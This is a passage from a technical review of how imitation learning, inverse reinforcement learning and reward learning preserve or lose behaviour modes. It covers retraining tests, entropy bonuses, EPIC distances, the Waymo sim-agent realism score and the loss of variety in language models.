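McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-practised policy supplies too many good clips, so the reward model learns little about the stages between bad behaviour and good, which a new policy has to pass through. Demonstrations may pose the same problem, since they usually contain only good behaviour. However, the paper cites one method of inverse reinforcement learning whose retrained policies matched the expert.

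A smaller experiment shows how a fresh policy can go wrong. The task was to stay in one of two connected rooms, and the original policy rarely visited the other. A single reward network sometimes gave spuriously high rewards there, and some fresh policies earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so the difference appeared only after retraining.

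### The retraining test in Bermuda World

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) introduced RAIRL, which generalises AIRL to other entropy bonuses, in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They ran the test in their Bermuda World, which has three targets at (−5, 10), (0, 10) and (5, 10). The agent starts at a random point on a line from (−5, 0) to (5, 0) and can move in eight directions.

At every step, the expert picks a target at random, with probability inversely proportional to the fourth power of the target's distance, then moves in whichever of the eight directions points most nearly at that target. At (0, 0) it goes straight up 44% of the time and takes each upward diagonal 28% of the time. It can switch targets on the way, but one unit below the middle target it heads there 99.7% of the time.

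Jeon and colleagues trained on 1,000 demonstrations with two kinds of reward model. One was an ordinary network that could output any number. The other, a *density-based* model, calculated the reward from the action probabilities of a second policy network inside it. With ordinary entropy, this reward is the logarithm of the action's probability plus a term that depends only on the state.

Policies trained alongside the two models imitated the expert about equally well. Among new policies trained on the frozen rewards, however, those trained on the density-based reward came closer to the expert. Evaluating only the original policies would not have revealed this difference.

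A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests why. The expert chose among four options with probabilities 0, 0, ⅓ and ⅔. As the learner improved, it stopped trying the first two options, so the ordinary network had no recent data about them and failed to recover their rewards. The density-based model did recover them, because its four probabilities must add up to 1.

A wrong reward for an unused option does no harm until a fresh policy tries it. With ordinary entropy, the correct rewards for the last two options are log ⅓ and log ⅔, or −1.10 and −0.41. Suppose training leaves one unused option with a reward of 0. A fresh policy with the matching entropy bonus would choose it half the time. During the original training, the classifier would have lowered that reward as soon as the policy began to overuse the option, but a frozen reward can't change.

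The Bermuda World test compared the learner's action probabilities with the expert's at states from 30 of the learner's own runs. It measured the difference with Bregman divergences, a family that includes reverse KL and squared distance. These divergences are more sensitive to lost behaviours than average reward would be. At (0, 0), a policy that always goes straight up has a squared distance of 0.47 from the expert, while a policy that picks among the eight directions at random has a distance of only 0.22. Halfway to the middle target, though, the distances are 0.17 and 0.38. An average over a whole run therefore mixes lost targets with other errors, and a count of targets reached would be easier to interpret.

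Jeon and colleagues' method failed the retraining test on simulated bodies. The original policies passed the usual evaluation by matching the expert's score on three of the four bodies tested, but when new policies were trained on the frozen rewards, the divergence did not fall properly. The researchers attribute this to the larger variance of training with continuous actions.

### Coverage depends on the reward and the optimiser together

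If a retrained policy uses only one route, the learned reward may still be high for the others. Suppose the reward is 1.00 for reaching one goal, 0.98 for reaching a second and 0 for reaching neither. A policy that simply maximises the reward always chooses the first goal, even though the reward for the second is nearly as high.

Adding an entropy bonus changes the result. With ordinary entropy and a bonus of strength τ, often called the *temperature*, the best policy chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(reward/τ). At τ = 0.1 the odds between the two goals are exp(0.02/0.1), or 1.22 to 1. At τ = 0.01 they are 7.4 to 1. The Tsallis bonus of Lee and colleagues leads to a different rule, in which the gap between the two probabilities is the gap in reward divided by τ, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives percentages for the first goal, the second goal and neither:

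| τ | Ordinary entropy | Tsallis entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.01 | 88 / 12 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.1 | 55 / 45 / 0 | 60 / 40 / 0 |
| 1 | 42.6 / 41.7 / 15.7 | 51 / 49 / 0 |

Raising the temperature τ restores coverage, but with ordinary entropy, raising it too far also causes failures. With the Tsallis bonus, the policy reaches both goals without failures at τ = 1, but never reaches the second goal when τ is 0.02 or less. Reports of retraining tests should therefore state the type and strength of the bonus.

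Retraining should also use the same strength τ that was used to learn the reward. Suppose an expert goes left 60% of the time, and a method with τ = 1 recovers the correct rewards, log 0.6 and log 0.4. Retraining at τ = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split. At τ = 0.1 the policy goes left 98% of the time, and a policy that only maximises reward always goes left. Balanced demonstrations reduce this problem because the correct rewards for the two sides are then equal.

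Small errors matter more on long tasks because the policy responds to a route's total reward. If the reward underrates the right-hand route by 0.0001 per step, the gap after 1,000 steps is 0.1, ignoring discounting. At τ = 0.1, that gap turns an even split into 73–27, and at τ = 0.01 it practically eliminates the right-hand route.

The length of retraining can also change the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies from new random seeds on rewards that its method had repaired. The policies performed close to the optimum on simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic tasks. On the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair process had used. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps as the repair. That is sensible when using such a reward,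 but a test should also include longer runs, since a later user may train for longer.

Training several new policies on the same frozen reward, each from a different seed, helps separate the reward's effect from the optimiser's. Suppose each of ten policies uses only one side. If five go left and five go right, the reward is probably about equal for both sides, and the optimiser settles on one by chance. If all ten go left, the reward is probably higher for the left. Pooling runs hides collapse when testing a policy, but here the pooled count gives evidence about the reward.

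### A reward that changes in small steps

Han and colleagues use their compromise between the estimated expert and the current learner to make the reward itself more reliable. Their method, based on a technique called mirror descent, limits how far each new estimate can move the reward. Each round has four steps:

1. The current learner produces rollouts, and two classifiers compare them with the demonstrations. One compares states. The other compares actions and yields an estimate of the expert's policy.
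2. A third policy, used only to define the reward, fits the compromise, in which the estimate has weight η and the learner has weight 1 − η.
3. The reward for an action comes from its probability under this compromise, plus a score for how expert-like the state is.
4. The learner trains on that reward, and η shrinks before the next round.

With ordinary entropy, the compromise is proportional to (estimated expert)^η × (learner)^(1 − η). The table gives the share of left passes in the compromise when the estimate is right but the learner is lopsided, and when the learner is right but the estimate is badly wrong.

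| η | Estimate 50% left, learner 90% left | Estimate 99% left, learner 50% left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 61% |

A small η protects a balanced learner from a bad estimate, but it slows the recovery of a neglected side. At η = 0.1, a learner at 90% needs about 16 rounds to fall to 60%, even if the estimate stays correct and the learner reaches the compromise every time. This is a reason to start with a large η and reduce it gradually.

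Han and colleagues prove that the learner converges if η shrinks to zero while the sum of all its values grows without limit. The first condition lets errors in the estimates average out, and the second ensures that the learner can still move as far as it needs to. But the estimates determine which policy the learner converges to, so if they consistently omit one side, smaller steps do not restore it.

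In a small test with Gaussian policies, the average final divergence from the expert was 0.007 when η was reduced from 1 to 0.1, compared with 0.086 when η stayed at 1. In another test, a random expert chose among 100, 1,000 or 10,000 options, and the learner got 16 samples at a time. The mirror-descent method had a lower average divergence than RAIRL in all 14 comparisons with results for both, though many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Both tests measure how closely the policy trained alongside the reward matches the expert's whole distribution, but neither tests the reward by using it to train a new policy.

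Han and colleagues also plotted the reward in their four-goal world as a surface over possible actions. During training, the mirror-descent surface resembled the one estimated by adversarial training, and it became flatter as the learner approached the expert. They take this as a sign that the method prevents abrupt changes in the reward. However, the plotted quantity also includes the learner's entropy term. With ordinary entropy, this term should cancel the reward wherever the learner matches the compromise, so successful training should produce a flat surface at any step size.

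The surfaces also provide little evidence about coverage because they show only one state, (5, −1). That state is just 1.4 units from the nearest goal, at (6, 0), so an expert there has one sensible choice. A surface at the origin would have been more informative, since all four directions are equally good there.

Even at the origin, this type of reward could not have four separate peaks over actions, because the policy that defines it is a single Gaussian, whose logarithm has only one peak. Only the score for states could make several directions worthwhile. The density-based model of Jeon and colleagues has the same restriction when actions are continuous. In Bermuda World, the model could give high probability to several of the eight directions at once, so its success there may not extend to rewards for robots.

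### From goals reached to average return

Lee et al. and Han et al. both started with a four-goal toy world, where they checked which goals the learner reached. They then moved to bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where they instead compared the learner's average return under the true reward with a trained expert's.

Lee and colleagues tested four tasks, using 4 to 25 demonstrations from an expert trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated each experiment three times and scored each trained policy on 50 episodes. As the number of demonstrations increased, their Tsallis method had the highest return on three tasks. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it performed about as well as GAIL with a mixture of Gaussians. They tuned the number of Gaussians for the mixture policies. They conclude that a mixture explores better because it can search in several directions at once.

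Han and colleagues compared their method with RAIRL in 32 settings, which combined four bodies, 4 or 100 demonstrations and different entropy bonuses. Their method had the higher average return in 30 of them, and it also did better in all 16 comparisons with noise added to the demonstrations. On Walker2d with the least noise and Tsallis entropy, it scored 3,624 and RAIRL scored 2,732, both with standard deviations of about 1,000. The settings share bodies and probably demonstrations, so they are not independent tests, but the advantage is too consistent to be chance.

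These results are good evidence that both methods imitate a capable expert well, but they don't confirm the toy results about coverage. Neither paper gave the MuJoCo experts several known ways of doing the task. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, the expert and the learner were both single Gaussians, so there was no second peak to miss in any state. Even if an expert had two equally good gaits, a learner that kept only one could still earn the full return.

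Jeon and colleagues provide direct evidence that return is a poor substitute for comparing behaviour. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, RAIRL achieved similar returns with three different entropy bonuses, but the policies differed greatly in how closely their action probabilities matched the expert's. The bonus that corresponds to AIRL usually gave the worst match. The policies differed this much even though the expert's action distribution had only one peak in each state.

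Recent work still uses success and return to evaluate methods that could also be tested for coverage. In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a flow model that can represent several modes, then use it to teach a single-Gaussian student. The teacher scores the student's actions and suggests better ones. Only the student is deployed, so any variety of actions the teacher has learned for a given state is lost. The student had the best final performance on five of six tasks. In one test on Walker2d, its average return was 2,093, compared with the expert's 1,966, but return does not measure how faithfully the student reproduces the expert's behaviour.

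The same paper suggests another reason to be cautious about frozen rewards. Wan and colleagues report that a teacher trained in advance and then frozen gave poorly calibrated scores as the student's behaviour changed, so they train the teacher and student together. A retraining test doesn't update the teacher alongside the student, so a reward that works well in joint training could still fail the test.

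### Comparing rewards without retraining

Retraining is slow, and its result depends on the optimiser, so some researchers compare reward functions directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that retraining can also miss errors in the reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. A retrained policy still goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst option. For a vehicle, A could be the left-hand gap, B the right-hand gap and C a collision. A retraining test with the left-hand gap open would not reveal that the reward ranks a collision above the right-hand gap.

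Their measure, EPIC, compares two rewards in three steps:

1. It removes differences due to *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a long run, these additions depend only on the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best.
2. It calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. (This is coverage of transitions, not of behaviour modes.)
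3. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits *regret*, the return that a policy loses under the true reward because it was trained on the learned one. Low regret doesn't require coverage, because if two goals are equally good, a policy that always chooses the first has no regret.

A simple example shows how little the errors that matter here affect the EPIC distance. Suppose an agent chooses once among ten options, all weighted equally in the coverage distribution. The true reward is 1 for the first two options and 0 for the other eight. With a single choice, EPIC's first step only shifts each reward function by a constant, so the distance depends on their correlation alone.

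| Learned reward | EPIC distance | Shares of the two goals at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.98; others 0 | 0.006 | 88% and 12% |
| 1 and 1; others +0.1 or −0.1, four of each | 0.11 | 50% and 50% |
| 1 and 0.5; others 0 | 0.18 | 100% and 0% |
| 1 and 0; others 0 | 0.41 | 100% and 0% |

EPIC detects when a reward omits a goal entirely. But the first reward's EPIC distance is close to zero, even though a pure maximiser of that reward would never choose the second goal. The second reward preserves coverage completely, yet its distance is about 20 times as large.

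EPIC is also unaffected by the scale of the reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists scaling among the changes that preserve the best policy. This holds for a policy that only maximises reward, but with an entropy bonus of fixed strength, scaling changes how often the policy chooses each behaviour. Multiplying the rewards of 1.00 and 0.98 by ten leaves the EPIC distance unchanged but, at τ = 0.1, shifts the split from 55–45 to 88–12. Anyone using EPIC to predict coverage therefore has to compare the rewards' scales separately.

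The distance also depends on the choice of transitions. If the second goal in the last row of the table made up only 0.1% of the coverage distribution instead of 10%, with the other eight options taking up the difference, the distance would fall from 0.41 to 0.05, although the learned reward would still give that goal no reward. Gleave and colleagues recommend including all realistic transitions and often use random actions to generate them. On a complex body, random actions may almost never produce one of the demonstrated behaviours, so a test for lost modes should include demonstrations of each.

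Including more transitions can make the comparison less reliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those it was trained on, where its values can be inaccurate. A reward could then get a poor score because of transitions that no policy will make.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares how the learned and true rewards rank whole trajectories. The paper avoids retraining because its tasks are long and each policy takes a lot of compute to train. It also argues that ranking a diverse set of trajectories tests more of the reward than examining only the best policy. This comparison could reveal that a learned reward ranks right-hand passes below crashes. But a ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are, so it can't distinguish a second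 goal worth 0.98 from one worth 0.50.

A more direct check for lost behaviours is to add up the learned reward over held-out demonstrations of each mode. Dividing the gap between two modes' totals by the temperature gives a rough prediction of the odds that an optimal policy would choose one over the other. This requires mode labels but no retraining. It can't detect a spuriously high reward for something that no demonstration contains, as in the two-room task, so the retraining test is still needed.

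### A coverage test on a simulated body

An experiment to test whether the toy results hold in realistic tasks would keep the same measure and change only the simulated body. It could use a four-legged body with several goals at equal distances, and Vahabpour and colleagues have already used one that walks in six directions. The demonstrations should be split evenly among the goals and be about equally good for each. The reward model and the fresh policies must both be able to represent several modes in one state, which rules out single Gaussians.

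After learning the reward, the experimenters would freeze it and train several fresh policies on it, with the same entropy bonus as before. They would run each policy many times from the centre and count the goals it attempts. They would also train policies on the true reward, because a policy that collapses there has an optimiser problem that no learned reward can fix. Finally, they would block the goal that the fresh policies prefer and train again. The likely interpretations are:

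| Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | After blocking the preferred goal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several goals | Several goals | Other goals | The reward kept the behaviours |
| Several goals | One goal | Another goal | The reward kept another behaviour but rates it slightly lower |
| Several goals | One goal | No goal | The reward lost the other behaviours |
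| One goal | One goal | Another goal | The optimiser collapses, and the reward may be sound |

Experimenters should also learn the reward several times, as McKinney and colleagues did, because training many fresh policies on one reward tests only that reward. The main obstacle is getting retraining to work at all on simulated bodies. The failure that Jeon and colleagues reported occurred with an ordinary expert and no requirement to cover several goals.

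## Evidence from driving simulators and language models

Developers use imitation learning to simulate traffic and train language models, but the training data rarely has labels for modes. Nobody has listed every sensible way to cross a junction or answer a question. Researchers therefore compare large sets of outputs with human data, but this can hide a missing behaviour.

### Why simulated drivers must cover what people do

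A self-driving car in a simulator will not move exactly as the recording vehicle did, so the other road users have to react to it. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes problems with two simple ways of simulating them. Replayed drivers look too aggressive because they never deviate from their recorded route, while drivers that follow simple rules are too accommodating. A realistic simulator has to match the full distribution of human behaviour.

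Leaving out an uncommon behaviour can make a safety estimate useless. Suppose 5% of drivers pull out in front of the test vehicle, and it crashes in 10% of those encounters and never otherwise. The true crash rate is 0.5%, but a simulator without such drivers would estimate it as zero. Montali and colleagues similarly argue that simulators that prune collisions trim the tail of the distribution, because they remove distracted drivers who exist on real roads.

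An early study, *Triple-GAIL* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2020), added manoeuvre labels to 150 highway recordings, with 50 each of changing lane to the left, keeping lane and changing lane to the right. One network learned to select a manoeuvre from the traffic situation, and a policy learned to carry it out. The policy got through the road segment without a collision in 80.9% of runs, compared with 73.9% for GAIL and 6.8% for behavioural cloning. Fei and colleagues blame mode collapse for the weaker results, but they do not report how often each policy attempted each manoeuvre.

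### The driver's choices and chance in the surroundings

When demonstrations have no labels, researchers often use a hidden code, which an encoder infers from the whole recorded trajectory during training. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) shows how this approach can go wrong when the surroundings are also unpredictable.

Their example is a car at a traffic light that is red half the time. The encoder has access to what the driver did next, so the code may record "stop" or "go". The policy can then reproduce every recording by following the code and ignoring the light. At deployment there is no future to encode, so the code is random and the policy disobeys the light half the time, even if real drivers do so in only 1% of cases.

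A better code would record only whether the driver is paying attention, which the driver controls. Both codes fit the training data perfectly, so the fit does not reveal the problem. Counting stops and starts would not reveal it either, because the faulty policy still stops half the time.

The remedy is to train the policy partly on random codes, like those it receives at deployment. No recording shows what the driver should have done under a random code, so a classifier is used to assess whether the resulting behaviour looks human. Driving through a red light does not look human, so the policy learns to respond to the light itself.

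Igl and colleagues first tested this in a toy world with two slowly moving goals, whose starting positions and directions vary. The expert prefers the lower goal in 75% of runs, so the test checks whether a learner copies that preference. They scored the learner by the JS divergence between its distribution over the two goals and the expert's. A learner that always chooses the lower goal would score 0.096 nats, and one that chooses both goals equally often would score 0.034.

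Every policy used a mixture of two bell curves, so it could represent both goals in one state. Over 20 training runs, policies with the naive hidden code matched the expert's preference well but performed the task less well. The new method performed the task better than a plain adversarial learner and matched the expert's preference much better.

The larger test used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has about 487,000 recorded segments of nine seconds each. The last two columns give JS divergences in thousandths:

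| Policy | Segments with a collision | Closest rollout (m) | Choice of direction | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 1.2% | – | – | – |
| Adversarial, no code | 5.4% | 1.34 | 1.32 | 3.81 |
| Naive hidden code | 35.1% | 1.12 | 1.76 | 2.54 |
| New method, continuous code | 4.2% | 1.15 | 0.43 | 2.17 |

"Closest rollout" is the average distance between the recorded route and the nearest of 16 simulated ones, known as minADE. It is a common test of coverage, since a policy that never turns right will be far from every recorded right turn. But the other 15 rollouts don't affect the value. The naive policy has the lowest value of the three but collides in more than a third of segments.

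The direction divergence compares the curvature of the lanes that drivers take where roads branch, pooled over the whole dataset. A policy that always turns left at some junctions and always right at others could match the pooled distribution while taking only one direction at each junction. Igl and colleagues leave matching the distribution in each situation to future work.

Some apparent modes reflect missing data rather than a driver's choice. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* that a driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording vehicle's sensors cannot detect. The recording shows a stop with no visible cause. A learner that covers every recorded behaviour will sometimes stop for no reason, so covering more of the data can make the simulation less realistic.

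### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a simulator receives about one second of traffic history and a map, then generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page explains the main difficulty: the dataset contains only one recorded future for each history, so the simulated and real distributions cannot be compared directly. The score instead measures how probable the recorded future is, judging by the 32 rollouts:

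1. For each scored road user, calculate features such as speed, turning rate, distance to the nearest object and whether it has left the road. The 2025 version has ten.
2. Pool each feature's values over all 32 rollouts and all time steps into a histogram.
3. Find the histogram's probability for the recorded value at each step, and take the geometric mean over steps and road users.
4. Take a weighted average over the features, then average over scenes.

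Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score for one scene as

Σ_d w_d [∏ P_d,a(k*_d,a,t)]^(1/|V|).

Here w_d is the weight of feature d, k* is the bin that contains the recorded value for road user a at time t, and P is that bin's share of the histogram. The product runs over the set V of scored road users and time steps.

The 2023 version had nine features, with double weight on collisions and road departures. Montali and colleagues report these scores:

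| Simulator | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything continues at constant velocity | 0.287 |
| A prediction model's likeliest future, copied 32 times | 0.575 |
| Winner of the 2023 challenge | 0.645 |
| The recorded future, copied 32 times | 0.722 |

Later scores use revised features and aren't comparable with the earlier ones. *TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator that won the 2025 challenge with a score of 0.7852. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) reports a later score of 0.7858. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists the copied recording at 0.833 under the same rules. The paper's own simulator, which lets engineers adjust traits such as speed and caution, scored 0.7145.

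According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal contest in 2026, though the leaderboards remain open. Ahmadi and colleagues report a score of 0.7867 for their 2026 simulator, just ahead of 0.7861 for the 2025 winner. These scores come from a comparison that gives every model full marks on traffic lights, so they differ slightly from the official ones.

### Would the score expose a missing behaviour?

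The score rewards variety to some extent. When Montali and colleagues sampled varied plans from a prediction model instead of repeating the most likely one, the model's score rose from 0.338 to 0.421. By the stated weights, however, more than half of that gain came from the collision and road-departure features. In the table above, 32 identical futures still scored 89% as high as the winner. The practical upper limit is also the score of 32 identical futures, though the simulator that produces them has access to the recorded future.

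Some missing behaviours cannot affect the score. Suppose a vehicle passes an obstacle in the middle of the road by changing lanes, then returns with an equal and opposite manoeuvre. A mirror-image pass on the other side has the same speeds, turning rates and distances once the values are pooled over time, so a simulator that always passes on the left scores as well as one that uses both sides.

Even when a behaviour does affect the features, the score can favour exaggerating the common choice. Suppose 70% of drivers go at a certain kind of junction and 30% wait, and the two choices put a feature such as speed in different bins throughout. If the scene has one scored road user, a simulator that goes with probability q has an average score on that feature of

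0.7q + 0.3(1 − q).

The score is highest at q = 1, where always going scores 0.70. Copying the human shares scores 0.58 because the challenge averages probabilities over scenes. If it averaged their logarithms instead, copying the human shares would be optimal.

When several road users are scored and each chooses independently, a simulator whose drivers never wait scores poorly, because one recorded driver who waits can bring the scene's geometric mean close to zero. But the best-scoring simulator still has drivers go too often, in 84% of cases with two road users and 74% with five. The score is therefore better at detecting a missing behaviour than an underrepresented one.

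The metric is most sensitive to behaviours that have their own heavily weighted feature. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites an analysis of a hypothetical policy that behaves exactly like human drivers but never collides or leaves the road. This policy would score 0.72, compared with 0.82 for one that reproduces the recorded collision frequency. Some of the recorded collisions are probably labelling errors, so part of the difference comes from not reproducing mistakes in the data.

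A comparison by Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggests that the realism score can also miss a general loss of variety. They used hand-written rules to steer an existing simulator away from collisions and other violations at each step. The average distance between its rollouts and the recorded routes stayed at about 3.88 metres, but the distance for the closest rollout rose from 1.99 to 2.37 metres. The rollouts had probably become more alike, since the closest one was less accurate while the average was unchanged. The realism score fell only from 0.7647 to 0.7611.

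Much of the score doesn't depend on imitating people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies that learned by driving among copies of themselves, without being held close to human driving, scored 0.68, while a model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755. Any effect of missing human behaviour on the score has to fit within that fairly narrow range.

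Developers have also begun to train on the score. Ahmadi and colleagues used it as a reward, which raised their simulator's score from 0.7804 to 0.7830, while the distance for the closest rollout rose from 1.302 to 1.315 metres. When the reward instead penalised only collisions and road departures, the score fell to 0.7786 and the distance rose to 1.346 metres. Both increases in distance are what one would expect if reward training narrows behaviour, but they are small. Pei and colleagues follow reward training with another round of supervised training to bring the simulator back towards the recorded data. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that top scores may be levelling off partly because of the metric's limits.

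Even with one recorded future per scene, researchers could run a stricter test wherever a program can label the manoeuvres, as it can for turns at a mapped junction. They could collect the scenes where the simulator turns right in about 30% of its rollouts and check whether the recorded driver turned right in about 30% of them. A simulator that never turns right would fail the same check at 0%, because some recorded drivers did turn right. A simulator that always picks the same direction at a given junction would also fail if it is often wrong. The test cannot show whether each driver might have gone either way or whether 30% of them had already decided to turn right.

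### How language models can lose variety

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a form of behavioural cloning, developers train the model to give a high probability to each token of example answers. The model outputs a separate probability for every token, so several answers can remain possible without being blended. It can still lose answers if the examples lack variety. When each prompt has only one example answer, the model can memorise it during long training, as the policies of Chew Chia and colleagues did with one action per observation.

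In *distillation*, the expert is another model, called the teacher. In the simplest version, the student model clones text the teacher has written. A teacher can also supply its full probabilities for the next token at any point in any text, which no human demonstrator can do. The student is then no longer limited to seeing one action per state, but if it perfectly copies a collapsed teacher, it will be collapsed too.

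In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token, which helps the student recover from its own mistakes. This method often uses reverse KL, which can be slow to restore an answer that the student has almost stopped giving. Suppose the teacher outputs "heads" and "tails" equally often, but the student outputs "heads" with probability 0.999. The gradient on the student's log-odds is 0.499 under forward KL and only 0.007 under reverse KL, even when both are exact. If training uses only tokens that the student samples, "tails" will also appear in only about one in a thousand training answers.

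After supervised fine-tuning, developers often fit a reward to people's judgements of which of two answers is better, then train the model on that reward. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that if the penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward can eliminate the lower-reward answer.

The settings used to generate text can reduce variety further without changing the model. Sampling at temperature T makes each token's probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. A 60–40 split between two one-token answers becomes 69–31 at T = 0.5 and 88–12 at T = 0.2. Some systems also discard unlikely tokens. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 42% and 8%, and the system keeps only the most likely answers until their combined probability reaches 90%, the third never appears. A test of the model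 itself should therefore use T = 1 and discard no tokens.

### Questions with a known answer distribution

In language models, the nearest counterpart to a balanced multi-goal environment is a prompt with several equally valid answers, such as a request to choose "heads" or "tails" at random. The tester knows every mode and how often each should appear. When the answer is a single token, the tester can also read its probability directly from the model, which avoids sampling error.

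The prompt's wording should stay the same throughout. A model that always answers "heads" to some wordings and "tails" to others could look balanced over a hundred wordings. Varying the wording is the same mistake as pooling rollouts from different starting positions.

Testing each version of the model shows where variety disappears. With invented numbers:

| Version | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
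| Before fine-tuning | 58% | 42% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 38% |
| After reward training | 99% | 1% |

Here the loss comes almost entirely from reward training. According to GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, a shift from 62–38 to 99–1 under a reverse KL penalty of strength β requires a reward difference of about 4.1β. The tester can check this by calculating the learned reward for each answer. A difference of about 4.1β would mean the model had optimised its reward correctly. If there were no difference, the optimiser would be the likely cause.

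The result before fine-tuning is harder to interpret because human text may not be balanced. If people asked to pick a side of a coin say "heads" more often, a faithful imitator will too. A cleaner experiment would be to fine-tune the model on one prompt with 500 answers of each kind, so that any remaining preference would be a failure of imitation. The model could then be trained with a reward of 1 for either answer and 0 for anything else, so that the reward could not explain any further imbalance.

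The sequence model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* ended up far from the intended distribution after this general kind of training. It was much simpler than the models people use, so the result doesn't show how severe the problem is in practice.

Requests for stories or advice have no complete list of valid answers. Researchers can compare many responses to the same request to find out whether a model's answers are more alike than people's, or more alike than they were before reward training. They cannot tell from similarity alone which kinds of answer are missing, or whether the training examples ever contained them. The model may also still be able to give an answer that never appears in its responses. For example, a model that gives the same name whenever someone asks for one may list ten different names when asked for ten, which would show that it has kept the other names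 but seldom gives them first.
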